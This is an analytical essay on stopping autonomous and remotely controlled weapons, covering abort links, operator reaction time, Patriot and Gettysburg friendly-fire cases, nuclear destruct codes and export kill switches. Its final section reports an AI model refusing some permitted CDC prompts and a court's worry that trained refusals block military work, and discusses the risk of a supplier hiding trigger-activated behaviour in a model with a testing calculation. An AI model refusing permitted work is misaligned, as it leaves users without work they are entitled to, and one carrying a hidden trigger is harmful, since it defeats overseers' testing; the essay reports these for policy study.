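Two published figures would largely settle the question. One is link availability, the share of flight time during which a weapon can receive commands. The other is the abort success rate, the share of stop commands that take effect before the weapon strikes. Forces would need to measure both under realistic jamming and report them separately for each type of weapon and each stage of flight, because an average over the whole flight could be misleading. A link that works 99% of the time on a 20-hour mission is down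 for only 12 minutes, but if those are the 12 minutes around the attack, the abort success rate could be close to zero.

Testers could fly munitions with dummy warheads at a target, jam them, and send an abort at a random moment while the munitions could still turn away. They would need only 59 successful aborts in a row to be 95% confident that the true success rate under those conditions was at least 95%. They would have to repeat the trials as enemies developed better jammers.

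Armed forces have a good reason to keep detailed results secret, since an enemy could use them to work out how much jamming is enough. They could still publish broad ranges, or let legislators and independent testers see the full data. If a munition carried out 95% of abort commands under heavy jamming, that would be a strong case for relying on its operator. At only 30%, commanders would have to plan each launch as though they couldn't call the munition back, and limit its operating time and area accordingly.

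## Can a person notice and act in time?

A perfect radio link is no use if nobody sends the command. The supervisor has to be watching the right screen, notice something odd, and work out whether the weapon is making a mistake. They then have to decide that a stop will do more good than harm, and press the control while the weapon can still turn away or hold fire.

### Seconds needed and seconds available

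Suppose an alert operator takes two seconds to notice something odd, six to check it against other information, and two to decide and press the button. That makes ten seconds per weapon, which the table compares with the time available in three situations. (All the figures are illustrative.)

| Situation | Time available | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defence: a missile flying at 1 km/s appears 60 km away, and an equally fast interceptor has to meet it 15 km out | 30 seconds before launch, then 15 to abort the interceptor in flight | 10 seconds |
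| A loitering munition dives from 300 m at 45 degrees and 45 m/s | About 8 seconds, since a wave-off in the last second comes too late | 10 seconds |
| A swarm of 50 drones attacks over one minute | 60 seconds for all 50 | 500 seconds |

The missile-defence operator has time to spare only if they are already alert and have something to check the computer's conclusion against. Real crews can have even less time. Those defending ships in the Red Sea have seconds to decide whether to fire at an anti-ship missile, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet*.

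The munition's operator can gain time by preparing. Someone who has been watching the street since before the dive has already done most of the checking, and might need only three seconds to react if a child runs into view.

Preparation helps much less with the swarm, because the operator can examine only six of the 50 drones. If three drones have picked the wrong targets, the chance that the six include at least one of them is about one in three. A button that halts the whole swarm would replace 50 decisions with one, but it would also halt the 47 drones that are working properly, and the operator would still need a reason to press it. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) include software for coordinating drone swarms in their list of military AI already in service. They warn that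 failures of such systems can be hard to detect, because people can't always see what a decision was based on.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Extra time doesn't help an operator who has no reason to doubt the weapon. Late on 22 March 2003, an American Patriot missile hit a British Tornado that was coming in to land in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

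Patriot displays its computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. That night the icon showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew's equipment sent the coded signal that prompts friendly aircraft to identify themselves, and received no reply. Under the crew's rules, this counted as an attack, and they fired in self-defence.

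Several things had gone wrong before the icon appeared. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it was based on missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq had, and a Tornado descending towards its base matched it. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery had no codes loaded for a second identification system that all coalition aircraft were using. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had poor information about what else was in the air.

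The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But if the Tornado had really been a missile, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew. US Central Command found that the Patriot crew had acted within its procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

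After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before firing. They left batteries in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless somebody stops it, but kept the launchers on standby so that no missile could launch (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the Army's study of the human errors behind the shootdowns.

In April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the system was in automatic mode, the order caused it to fire, and the safeguard depended on the officer remembering this under pressure. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the supposed target, detected a US Navy F/A-18 there, and killed the pilot.

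Having more people watch didn't help either. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. People reading similar displays can easily make the same mistake.

Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the directing officer for not doing so. Hawley thinks the board judged in hindsight. The crew believed they were shooting at a ballistic missile, so they had no reason to abort, and he doubts they knew for certain that they had hit the F/A-18.

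The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq. In 30 days, Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board wanted operators to have more control over the system's major actions.

Hawley agrees that the Army trusted Patriot too much, but doubts that people can supervise such a system reliably. The general who asked for his study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who rarely intervene also lose the skill and situational awareness they need to do it well. After 2003 the Army taught crews to question the system's classifications, but similar errors still occurred in later tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

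### Five minutes aboard ship

Correcting a mistake can take a long time even after somebody has noticed it, as a more recent case shows. In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles within about a minute at two American Super Hornets returning to their carrier. One jet's crew ejected just before the missile hit, and the other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target.

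Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the carrier group's legal officer spotted friendly tracks where the "missile" was supposed to be at about the time of the cruiser's first launch, and a voice on the radio told the cruiser to stop shooting. The group's watch officer gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, about four minutes after the cruiser had launched both its missiles. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser's watch team didn't know the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had failed.

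The captain decided to fire, so this was not an autonomous weapon going wrong. But an autonomous weapon's supervisors would depend on the same kind of radio calls, identification equipment and chain of command.

### The anti-aircraft gun at Lohatla

Sometimes no one has time to act. On 12 October 2007, eight South African 35 mm anti-aircraft guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, for a live-firing exercise at Lohatla in the Northern Cape. The gun on the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung all the way to the left and fired along the line, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

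Defence minister Lekota told parliament that one barrel had fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second (*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, 2007). Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports the same number of shots in an eighth of a second, but that would be at least 120 a second from one barrel, far too fast for a gun of this kind. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports eight shells in two seconds, which is still barely enough time for a bystander to realise what is happening.

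Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) repeated an early press story that the gun fired hundreds of shells while an officer risked her life trying to stop it. That account contradicts the minister's figures. If the burst lasted two seconds or less, she could hardly have reached the gun before it ended.

The evidence suggests that a broken part caused the Lohatla accident, though people often cite it as a case of a robot weapon running amok. The gun was in manual mode, in which the crew aims it and clamps the barrel in place. Semono (2008) reports in *Lekota* that the military board of inquiry found a broken link between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A similar gun had failed the same way in another country, but the manufacturer hadn't told South Africa. According to Engelbrecht, the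 military and police investigations both ruled out a software fault and negligence.

The board's published recommendations for preventing another failure were that the army inspect and maintain the guns before training with them again, and that the guns get a safer design and new acceptance tests. Richard Young, a defence technology expert who disputed the finding on negligence, told Engelbrecht that end-stops, which keep a gun from turning outside a set arc, would have blocked the swing and cut the mounting's power. He believed they were not in place. The full report might settle whether they were, but according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*, the military had completed it and not published it when an opposition party demanded its release.

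### Automation bias

The Patriot crews' trust in their system is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. People may act on the system's wrong advice, or overlook a problem because it raised no alarm. A supervisor prone to the second error may not send a stop command until the weapon reports a fault.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested how readily future officers defer to such advice. In a 2025 experiment, 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, had ten or seven seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Some images hid part of the aircraft. After most answers, an AI system or a human analyst offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answers. The researchers compared the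 cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

The cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time and the civilians 11.6%. (The rates in the paper's summary tables are about twice as high, but their ratio is similar.) Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was human or AI made almost no difference to the cadets. The researchers take this as a sign that military education can produce well-judged trust in AI.

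There are reasons to be careful with that conclusion. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the civilians 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have more reason to take advice, so part of the gap may reflect skill at the task rather than resistance to bias. Participants also couldn't tell from the label "thoroughly tested" whether a given piece of advice was right, and Patriot's crews had likewise heard that their system was dependable. Each cadet made ten quick decisions in a survey that took about 12 minutes, which is very different from watching a screen through the night.

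The effort required also affects whether people act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to fix its errors when doing so took extra work, or when they already viewed AI favourably. This suggests that a stop control should take one movement to use, and that a supervisor shouldn't have to fill in a form to justify each use.

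*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers, who earned more by rushing and had no stake in the answers. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. That is encouraging for military use, although the Patriot crews were doing their own job and believed their lives depended on it.

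More reliable weapons may make the problem worse. In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A supervisor who has seen a weapon make 5,000 correct attacks has little reason to check the next one closely.

A supervisor who distrusts a machine can also cause deaths by overruling it when it is right. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues note that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

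### Why most alarms would be false

Since people are poor at watching for rare events, a force might have software watch the weapon and alert the supervisor. Suppose a weapon carries out 10,000 engagements, and 1 in 1,000 departs from what its commanders intended. The monitor catches 95% of departures and wrongly flags 2% of the other engagements. That sounds good, but the numbers come out as follows:

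- correct alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- false alarms: 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200
- share of alarms that are correct: 9.5 / 209.5 ≈ 4.5%

If the supervisor stopped the weapon at every alarm, about 95% of the stops would halt a weapon that was working. Bad engagements are so rare that even a small rate of false alarms, across thousands of sound engagements, produces many more false alarms than real ones. (The figures are illustrative.)

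Patriot had the same trouble in Iraq. By Hawley's count, 2 of its 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. The share was that high because there were so few real missiles to engage. Two mistaken engagements in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of only about 1 in 20,000.

Whether to stop at every alarm depends on how much harm a needless stop does. In the example there are 21 false alarms for each correct one, so stopping every time is worthwhile if one unintended engagement would do more harm than 21 needless stops. That is very likely true for a loitering munition, which can circle and try again. For an interceptor protecting a barracks from a ballistic missile, one needless stop could lead to more deaths than an unintended engagement would.

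A second monitor would help a lot if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. If it had the same error rates and a stop required both alarms, about nine departures and four sound engagements would be stopped, so nearly 70% of stops would be correct. However, the pair would miss one departure in ten instead of one in twenty, and the second check would take extra time. Most of the gain would disappear if both monitors used the same camera, because their errors would then be related.

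Supervisors may also stop responding to alarms. After 20 false alarms in a row, they are tempted to dismiss the next one without looking. If they ignored half of all alarms, they would catch fewer than half the departures, however good the monitor was.

### The damage done before a stop

If supervisors will sometimes be late, it matters how much damage a weapon can do before they stop it. Scharre argues that this damage matters more than how often the weapon fails. Defense One makes a similar case with the example of a weapon that works perfectly 99.99% of the time but fails very badly the rest of the time, and could keep attacking until it runs out of ammunition.

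The average number of wrongful attacks per mission is roughly

p × r × t

where p is the chance that the weapon fails on a mission, r is the number of wrongful attacks it makes per minute once it has failed, and t is the number of minutes until somebody stops it. The ammunition on board sets an upper limit on r × t.

A munition with a single warhead that fails on 1 mission in 100 averages 0.01 wrongful attacks per mission. An automatic gun might fail on only 1 mission in 10,000 but then attack something every two seconds. If its supervisors need five minutes to stop it, as long as the *Gettysburg*'s group went without a cease-fire order, it makes 150 wrongful attacks each time it fails. Its average is 0.015 per mission, 50% higher than the munition's, even though it fails one-hundredth as often.

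In this formula the failure rate and the damage count equally, since halving either one halves the average. There are still two good reasons to limit the damage first. First, a low failure rate is very hard to establish by testing, whereas warheads are easy to count. Second, 150 wrongful attacks in five minutes could be far worse than 150 spread over several years, particularly if they hit another country's troops. Defense One calls the extreme case a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms helped wipe nearly 10% off the Dow Jones share index in minutes.

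One reply is to run the weapon more slowly unless speed is necessary. Patriot's semi-automatic mode, in which the system fires only when an operator authorises it, would have been fast enough for much of the air traffic over Iraq. Hawley accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles requires something close to full autonomy. A crew using the slower mode would have to switch when a salvo arrived, and changing settings in a hurry is itself dangerous, as the F/A-18 shootdown showed. Extra time also does not guarantee a better decision, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and still fired.

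Automatic monitors can act faster than any supervisor. After the flash crash, regulators introduced "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices plunge, and Defense One proposes a version for weapons that relies on a human. A fully automatic one could cut a gun's power if it fired more than five times in a minute, but it would also disable the gun during a real attack by 12 missiles. The most dependable cut-outs enforce limits that a working weapon never needs to cross. A gun on a firing range has no reason to point at the gun next to it, so an end-stop that prevents this doesn't interfere with legitimate firing.

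Sending weapons in smaller batches can limit the harm from a fault even when nobody can stop them after launch. Suppose 100 drones share a fault that makes them attack the wrong kind of vehicle. Launched together, they could make 100 wrongful attacks. If the force instead sends ten at a time, checks the results after each batch, and stops when it finds the fault, the average number of wrongful attacks falls to about 12, assuming each check has an 80% chance of revealing the fault. With 15 minutes for each check, the whole attack takes over two hours longer. That delay is reasonable when the target is a supply depot that won't move, but it makes the method useless against missiles due to land within a minute.

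## Who else could use the switch?

A single button would let an operator stop a swarm of 50 drones at once, but an enemy who got hold of it could defeat the attack. Any channel that can disable a weapon has this problem. An enemy might forge the command, a thief might steal the code, and the supplier that built the channel might keep a way to use it. In a coup or a civil war, one faction could disarm another.

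The main defence is to authenticate each command. If that check fails, the damage can be much worse than from an ordinary fault, which often disables one weapon at a time. An enemy with a stolen code could disable every weapon that accepts it, whenever they chose. Giving each weapon its own code limits the loss, unless the enemy steals the whole list.

### Test missiles and deployed missiles

American test ranges fit command-destruct systems even to missiles designed to carry nuclear warheads. In November 2023 the Air Force ended the test flight of a Minuteman III after an "anomaly", according to SpaceWar. There is no public evidence that deployed American nuclear missiles carry similar systems, although an unauthorised launch could do far more harm than a stray test missile.

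Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran US land-based missiles during the Cold War, didn't want them to have a recall or self-destruct mechanism. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes General Power, who warned that such a mechanism would let knowledgeable agents "dud" the weapon. It also quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser, who wrote that SAC feared the Soviet Union might find a way to detonate all the missiles in mid-flight.

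That risk is acceptable on a test range because an enemy gains little by destroying one unarmed missile. In a nuclear war, the enemy would have a strong reason to try, because destroying the whole force this way could decide the war.

### Frankel's proposal for recalling a nuclear missile

Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990) that engineers could overcome SAC's objection. He pointed out that a 1971 agreement already required the United States and the Soviet Union to make every effort to render harmless or destroy any of their own nuclear weapons involved in an accident or unauthorised launch. But he found that the United States had never deployed a way to do this after launch, and he searched for an official study of the idea and found none.

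Frankel called his system a "destructive action link". Satellites would detect the heat of a ballistic missile's engines, and a control centre would establish whether anyone had authorised the launch. If nobody had, it would send a destruct code through a satellite. He calculated that a 12-watt transmitter in geostationary orbit would be powerful enough. At the data rate he assumed, a 32-bit code would take a fifth of a second to send.

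Only people who could authorise a launch could order a missile destroyed. If the president delegated launch authority to a lower command, the authority to destroy missiles would go with it. Without this rule, an officer could destroy a missile that a superior had lawfully launched.

Deciding whether a launch was authorised could easily take longer than the few minutes the engines burn. Frankel therefore wanted to be able to destroy the warheads later, high above the Earth. Disarming them would be cheaper, but the target country couldn't see that it had happened and might retaliate. It might not trust a conventional explosion either, since the launching country could fake one. Frankel's most convincing signal was a very small nuclear explosion in space, which the target country's satellites could confirm. A cruise missile could instead turn away and fly out over an ocean.

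#### Stolen codes

An enemy would have almost no chance of guessing the code. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a missile could stop accepting codes after, say, 100 attempts. The chance of a correct guess would then be about 1 in 43 million. Even against 1,000 missiles, each with its own code, the chance of destroying at least one would be about 1 in 43,000.

Espionage is harder to rule out. Frankel proposed changing the codes regularly, storing them in separate places, and splitting each one so no single centre held all of it. He admitted that no general principle could reduce the risk to zero, although McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, had told him that the president "would want to be told that there is no risk".

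Frankel's answer was a separate "disable code" that would permanently switch off the destruct mechanism. The mechanism would stay on in peacetime and during a crisis. Once leaders had irrevocably decided to fight a nuclear war, they could send the disable code, and stolen destruct codes would then be useless.

This is clever, but it adds another code to protect. Somebody who launched a missile without authority would also want to send the disable code, so that nobody could destroy the missile in flight. Frankel suggested that senior leaders keep the disable codes even when they had delegated authority to launch. But in a war those leaders might be dead or out of contact, and the missiles would then fly with the destruct mechanism still on, as SAC feared.

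#### The effect on deterrence

Deterrence depends on what an enemy believes. If Soviet leaders had wrongly thought they could destroy American missiles in flight, they might have been more willing to attack, even though the codes were safe.

Frankel thought his system could also strengthen deterrence. Under a policy of "launch on warning", a country fires its missiles before incoming ones can destroy them, which leaves its leaders only minutes to decide whether the attack is real. A recallable missile would give them about 20 more minutes. An enemy might find the threat to launch more credible, and leaders could destroy the missiles in flight if the alarm proved false. The danger is that leaders would launch more readily if they thought they could change their minds. Frankel acknowledged that a president might use recallable missiles to "play chicken", though he considered this unrealistic.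 The other side would also see the missiles coming and might not wait to find out whether the country that launched them would destroy them.

Frankel's calculations largely answer the objection that an enemy could guess the code, but they do much less to address the risk from spies and insiders, which was probably always more serious.

### Locks that withhold permission

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. According to War on the Rocks, the links protect warheads and bombs in storage and transit and stop anyone who steals a weapon from detonating it. The United States began fitting them to its nuclear weapons overseas in the 1960s.

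A warhead with a permissive action link doesn't arm if someone loses the code or the officer who has it is killed, whereas a missile keeps flying if a destruct command doesn't arrive. A thief with an unlock code still needs the weapon, but an enemy with a destruct code could use the code from thousands of kilometres away.

An enemy might use a lock to keep a weapon from being fired. If an attack killed everyone who had the codes or cut off their communications, the surviving weapons would be useless. In 1990, thousands of American naval weapons still had no permissive action links, and the Navy relied on its crews' procedures instead. Frankel found that retired submarine commanders were "implacably opposed" to the links. His own system also made them uncomfortable, but some preferred it to the links because it wouldn't prevent a captain from firing.

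According to the Arms Control Association, American safeguards make it far easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one. They are there to stop anyone other than the president from launching nuclear weapons. When the president orders a launch, the Pentagon's war room sends the crews the unlock codes along with the order. Blair (2020) was describing this case in *Loose Cannons* when he wrote that designers built the command system to "speedily enable, not block" the use of nuclear weapons.

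The best argument for having both a lock and a destruct mechanism is that if a president orders a launch because of a false alarm, only the destruct mechanism could correct the mistake.

### Always and never

The owner of a stop mechanism wants it to work every time they use it and never when anyone else does. Measures that help with one of these goals often hurt the other. For example, requiring two officers to approve a stop makes it harder for one of them to misuse it, but the stop fails if either is asleep.

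| Mechanism | If an enemy blocks the signal | If an enemy has the code |
|---|---|---|
| A command that stops the weapon | The owner can't stop it | The enemy can stop it |
| A lock that needs a code before use | The owner can't use the weapon if the code has to come by radio | A thief who has the weapon can use it |
| Permission that expires unless renewed | The weapon stops working when its permission runs out | A thief who has the weapon can keep using it |

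Some designs do improve both sides of the trade-off. Suppose a spy has a 1% chance of stealing whatever a command centre holds, and an attack has a 10% chance of destroying the centre. If one centre holds the whole code, the risk of theft is 1% and the risk of losing the code is 10%. If three centres hold one part each and all three parts are necessary, the risk of theft falls to one in a million, but the risk of losing the code rises to 27%. Frankel also described codes that need only some of their parts. If any two of the three are enough, the risk of theft is about 0.03% and the risk of losing the code is about 3%, both much better than with a single centre. (These figures are illustrative and assume that the centres fail independently. One spy in the office that issues the codes would defeat all three designs.)

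Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on what the stop command prevents. Suppose a force flies 1,000 missions in a war, five weapons depart from what their commanders intended, and a stop command halts four of them. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that the enemy steals the command and disables all 1,000 weapons. On average, the mechanism prevents four unintended engagements and causes 20 missions to fail. It is therefore worth having if an unintended engagement does more harm than five failed missions, which is plausible for munitions flying over a town.

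However, the average of 20 lost missions reflects a small chance of losing 1,000 at once, and a force that could absorb 20 scattered failures might not survive that. Using different codes and equipment for different units would help, because an enemy would then have to succeed several times.

### Kill switches in exported weapons

A force may also want to stop a weapon it no longer possesses. In June 2014 the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, along with three army divisions' worth of American-supplied equipment, including helicopters and M1 Abrams tanks. ISIS used some of this equipment to take the Mosul Dam from Kurdish forces, and the United States later bombed weapons it had supplied.

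Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor who studies the internet, responded with Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*. He noted that thefts of iPhones had plummeted after Apple let owners disable stolen phones, and asked why tanks and missiles shouldn't have the same protection. He considered three possible holders of the switch:

- The army that receives the weapons could disable those it loses. This is the simplest arrangement.
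- The country that supplies them could keep the switch and use it to enforce the terms of the sale. Zittrain expected many buyers to go elsewhere.
- The UN Security Council could hold it and vote on when to use it. Vetoes would usually prevent this, but the Council had managed to agree on an arms embargo against al-Qaeda.

Zittrain worried that a switch might fail when needed, and even more that an enemy might trigger it. He therefore suggested that weapons expire unless they receive a coded renewal from a satellite. He said in Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?* that a hacker could then do no worse than keep a weapon working past its expiry date. That is true of forged signals, but an enemy who jammed the renewals for long enough would disable weapons still in the right hands. A longer interval between renewals makes jamming less of a threat but gives a thief more time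 with a working weapon.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier linked to the proposal in a blog post, *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014), and many of his readers disliked it. Commenters argued that people who hold a weapon for long enough can remove the switch, and that soldiers should simply destroy equipment they are about to lose. One pointed out that munitions can sit in a bunker for 20 years with the power off, which is a problem for any design that depends on a running clock.

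Zittrain accepted that physical possession is often "game over" for security, but thought the lock could still delay the use of captured equipment. The fall of Mosul supports him. ISIS took the dam about two months after the city, so a lock that took three months to remove would have kept the captured tanks out of the battle for the dam. It would have helped much less over the years of fighting that followed. Destroying the equipment is more reliable if soldiers have time to do it, but in Mosul the army fled.

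Even the simplest arrangement needs good records. After a rout, the Iraqi government would have had to work out which tanks ISIS had captured and which its own crews were still driving, or it might have disabled both. If the government had split, the faction that controlled the codes could have disarmed the other.

Zittrain himself also objected that a supplier who believes it can switch weapons off may send more of them to unreliable allies. Suppose, for illustration, that a government ships 1,000 missiles without switches and loses 10% to its enemies, who then have 100 working missiles. Now suppose that switches persuade it to ship 3,000 and it again loses 10%. If the switches disable half of those 300, its enemies have 150 working missiles. The switches would have to disable at least two-thirds of the stolen missiles to keep that number from exceeding 100.

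### The F-35 and the alleged switch

Zittrain remarked that any secret kill switches already in exported weapons would presumably be used rarely, since using one would destroy buyers' trust. In March 2025, people in several European countries began asking whether the F-35, an American stealth fighter that many allies fly, had such a switch. The Trump administration had just cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, and buyers worried that it might put similar pressure on them. Fortune (2025) reported that Canada and Portugal were reconsidering the aircraft.

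Officials denied that there was a switch. Belgium's chief of defence said there was "no indication" that remote disabling was possible, and the Swiss defence ministry said nobody could block its jets from outside. On 18 March the Pentagon office that runs the programme said, "There is no kill switch" (Breaking Defense, 2025). *There Is No Kill Switch*, an article on the website of the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, traces the story to an unsubstantiated rumour on social media.

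The American denials are weak evidence on their own, since anyone with a secret switch would deny having it. Buyers can't fully check, because many of the jet's electronics are sealed. But nobody has produced evidence that the switch exists, and TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* found none.

TWZ did find extensive evidence that the jets depend on American support. Operators draw on a global supply of spare parts that is short even in peacetime, and they must send the sealed components to designated facilities for repair. The jet also relies on mission data files, which contain information about enemy air defences and help it find a route past them. Partner countries pay for an American unit to program these files, and under US policy they can't run independent tests outside the continental United States. Britain asked for its own reprogramming laboratory, but the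 United States refused in 2009, according to the aviation analyst Bill Sweetman.

Withdrawing this support would take effect more slowly than a switch. Suppose a country has 40 working jets and loses 5% of those remaining each week for lack of parts (an illustrative rate). It would still have 38 after a week and about 20 after three months. The country could fight a short war, though outdated mission data would make its jets easier to detect and shoot down. It would also see the support being withdrawn and could protest, negotiate or look for other suppliers, whereas a switch could ground the whole fleet on the first morning of a war.

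The United States has shown that it will exclude a partner from the F-35 programme. In 2019 it removed Turkey because Turkey had bought Russian air-defence missiles, and it kept jets that Turkey had paid for. Israel protected itself by negotiating the right to install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance. It is the only F-35 operator to have done so, but it still needs parts from abroad.

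Justin Bronk of RUSI, a British defence think tank, argued that a country that also relies on American munitions, satellites and targeting has bigger problems than the jet. He estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35. Proof that the jet had no kill switch would not remove a buyer's other dependencies.

### Anthropic and the US Department of War

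A dispute in 2026 raised the same question about AI. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to American defence agencies on terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk. The department used two laws to do this, as Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief, so the case went to two courts.

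#### What each side said about switching Claude off

The department originally argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with the company, wrote on 2 March that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model or alter its behaviour during operations. Government lawyers repeated the warning in a court filing two weeks later, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. In a declaration dated 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut off the department's use of it.

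Anthropic replied in its appeal that it had no "kill switch" and couldn't see what the military did with a deployed model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). In California it gave more detailed evidence, saying that it hands the model to the department or a contractor and has no access to it afterwards. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and the company can't update it like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations.

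The government then changed its argument. In a second declaration, dated 24 March, Michael no longer claimed that Anthropic could shut Claude off and discussed only the danger from new versions. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern", and that the threat was "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might hide harmful behaviour in a new version.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, treats Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Judge Rita Lin found no articulable reason to suspect the company of planning sabotage, and noted that many defence software suppliers could try to hide something in an update. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated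 against Anthropic for its public criticism.

Poisoning is still a problem in principle, whoever the supplier is. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves only in response to a cue that appears in 1 in 100,000 prompts. A test with 10,000 random prompts would have about a 10% chance of including the cue, and a 95% chance would take about 300,000 prompts. The department does test each new model, and the judge noted that nothing in its record explained why those tests would be inadequate.

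#### Restrictions built into the model

The department won the other case, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), by two votes to one on 25 September. While the law at issue in California concerns sabotage by an "adversary", RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that the law in this case covers manipulation by "any person". The majority held that this law doesn't require a bad motive.

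The majority counted Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, even though the company does this openly. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the department could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse work the military considered necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reported.

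A model that refuses a task is more like a weapon with a built-in limit than one with a remote switch. The military can discover the refusal in testing and decide not to use the model for that task. It can't prepare in the same way for a supplier that might intervene at any moment. But testing won't reveal every refusal, and an unexpected one during an operation could be as damaging as a shutdown. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude, not the one built for national security work, refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

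According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the disputed terms of use were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them on the military's systems. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. Having to call a supplier for permission would be a poor arrangement in combat, even if the supplier couldn't physically prevent the operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the government on similar grounds, arguing that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses.

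On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it.

#### Dependence on one supplier

As with the F-35, the supplier's clearest power was its ability to stop supplying. Anthropic said in its complaint that Claude was reportedly the only leading AI model on the department's classified systems. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the ban in February, he said Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months while the department switched to another supplier. The company had already offered to help with the move.

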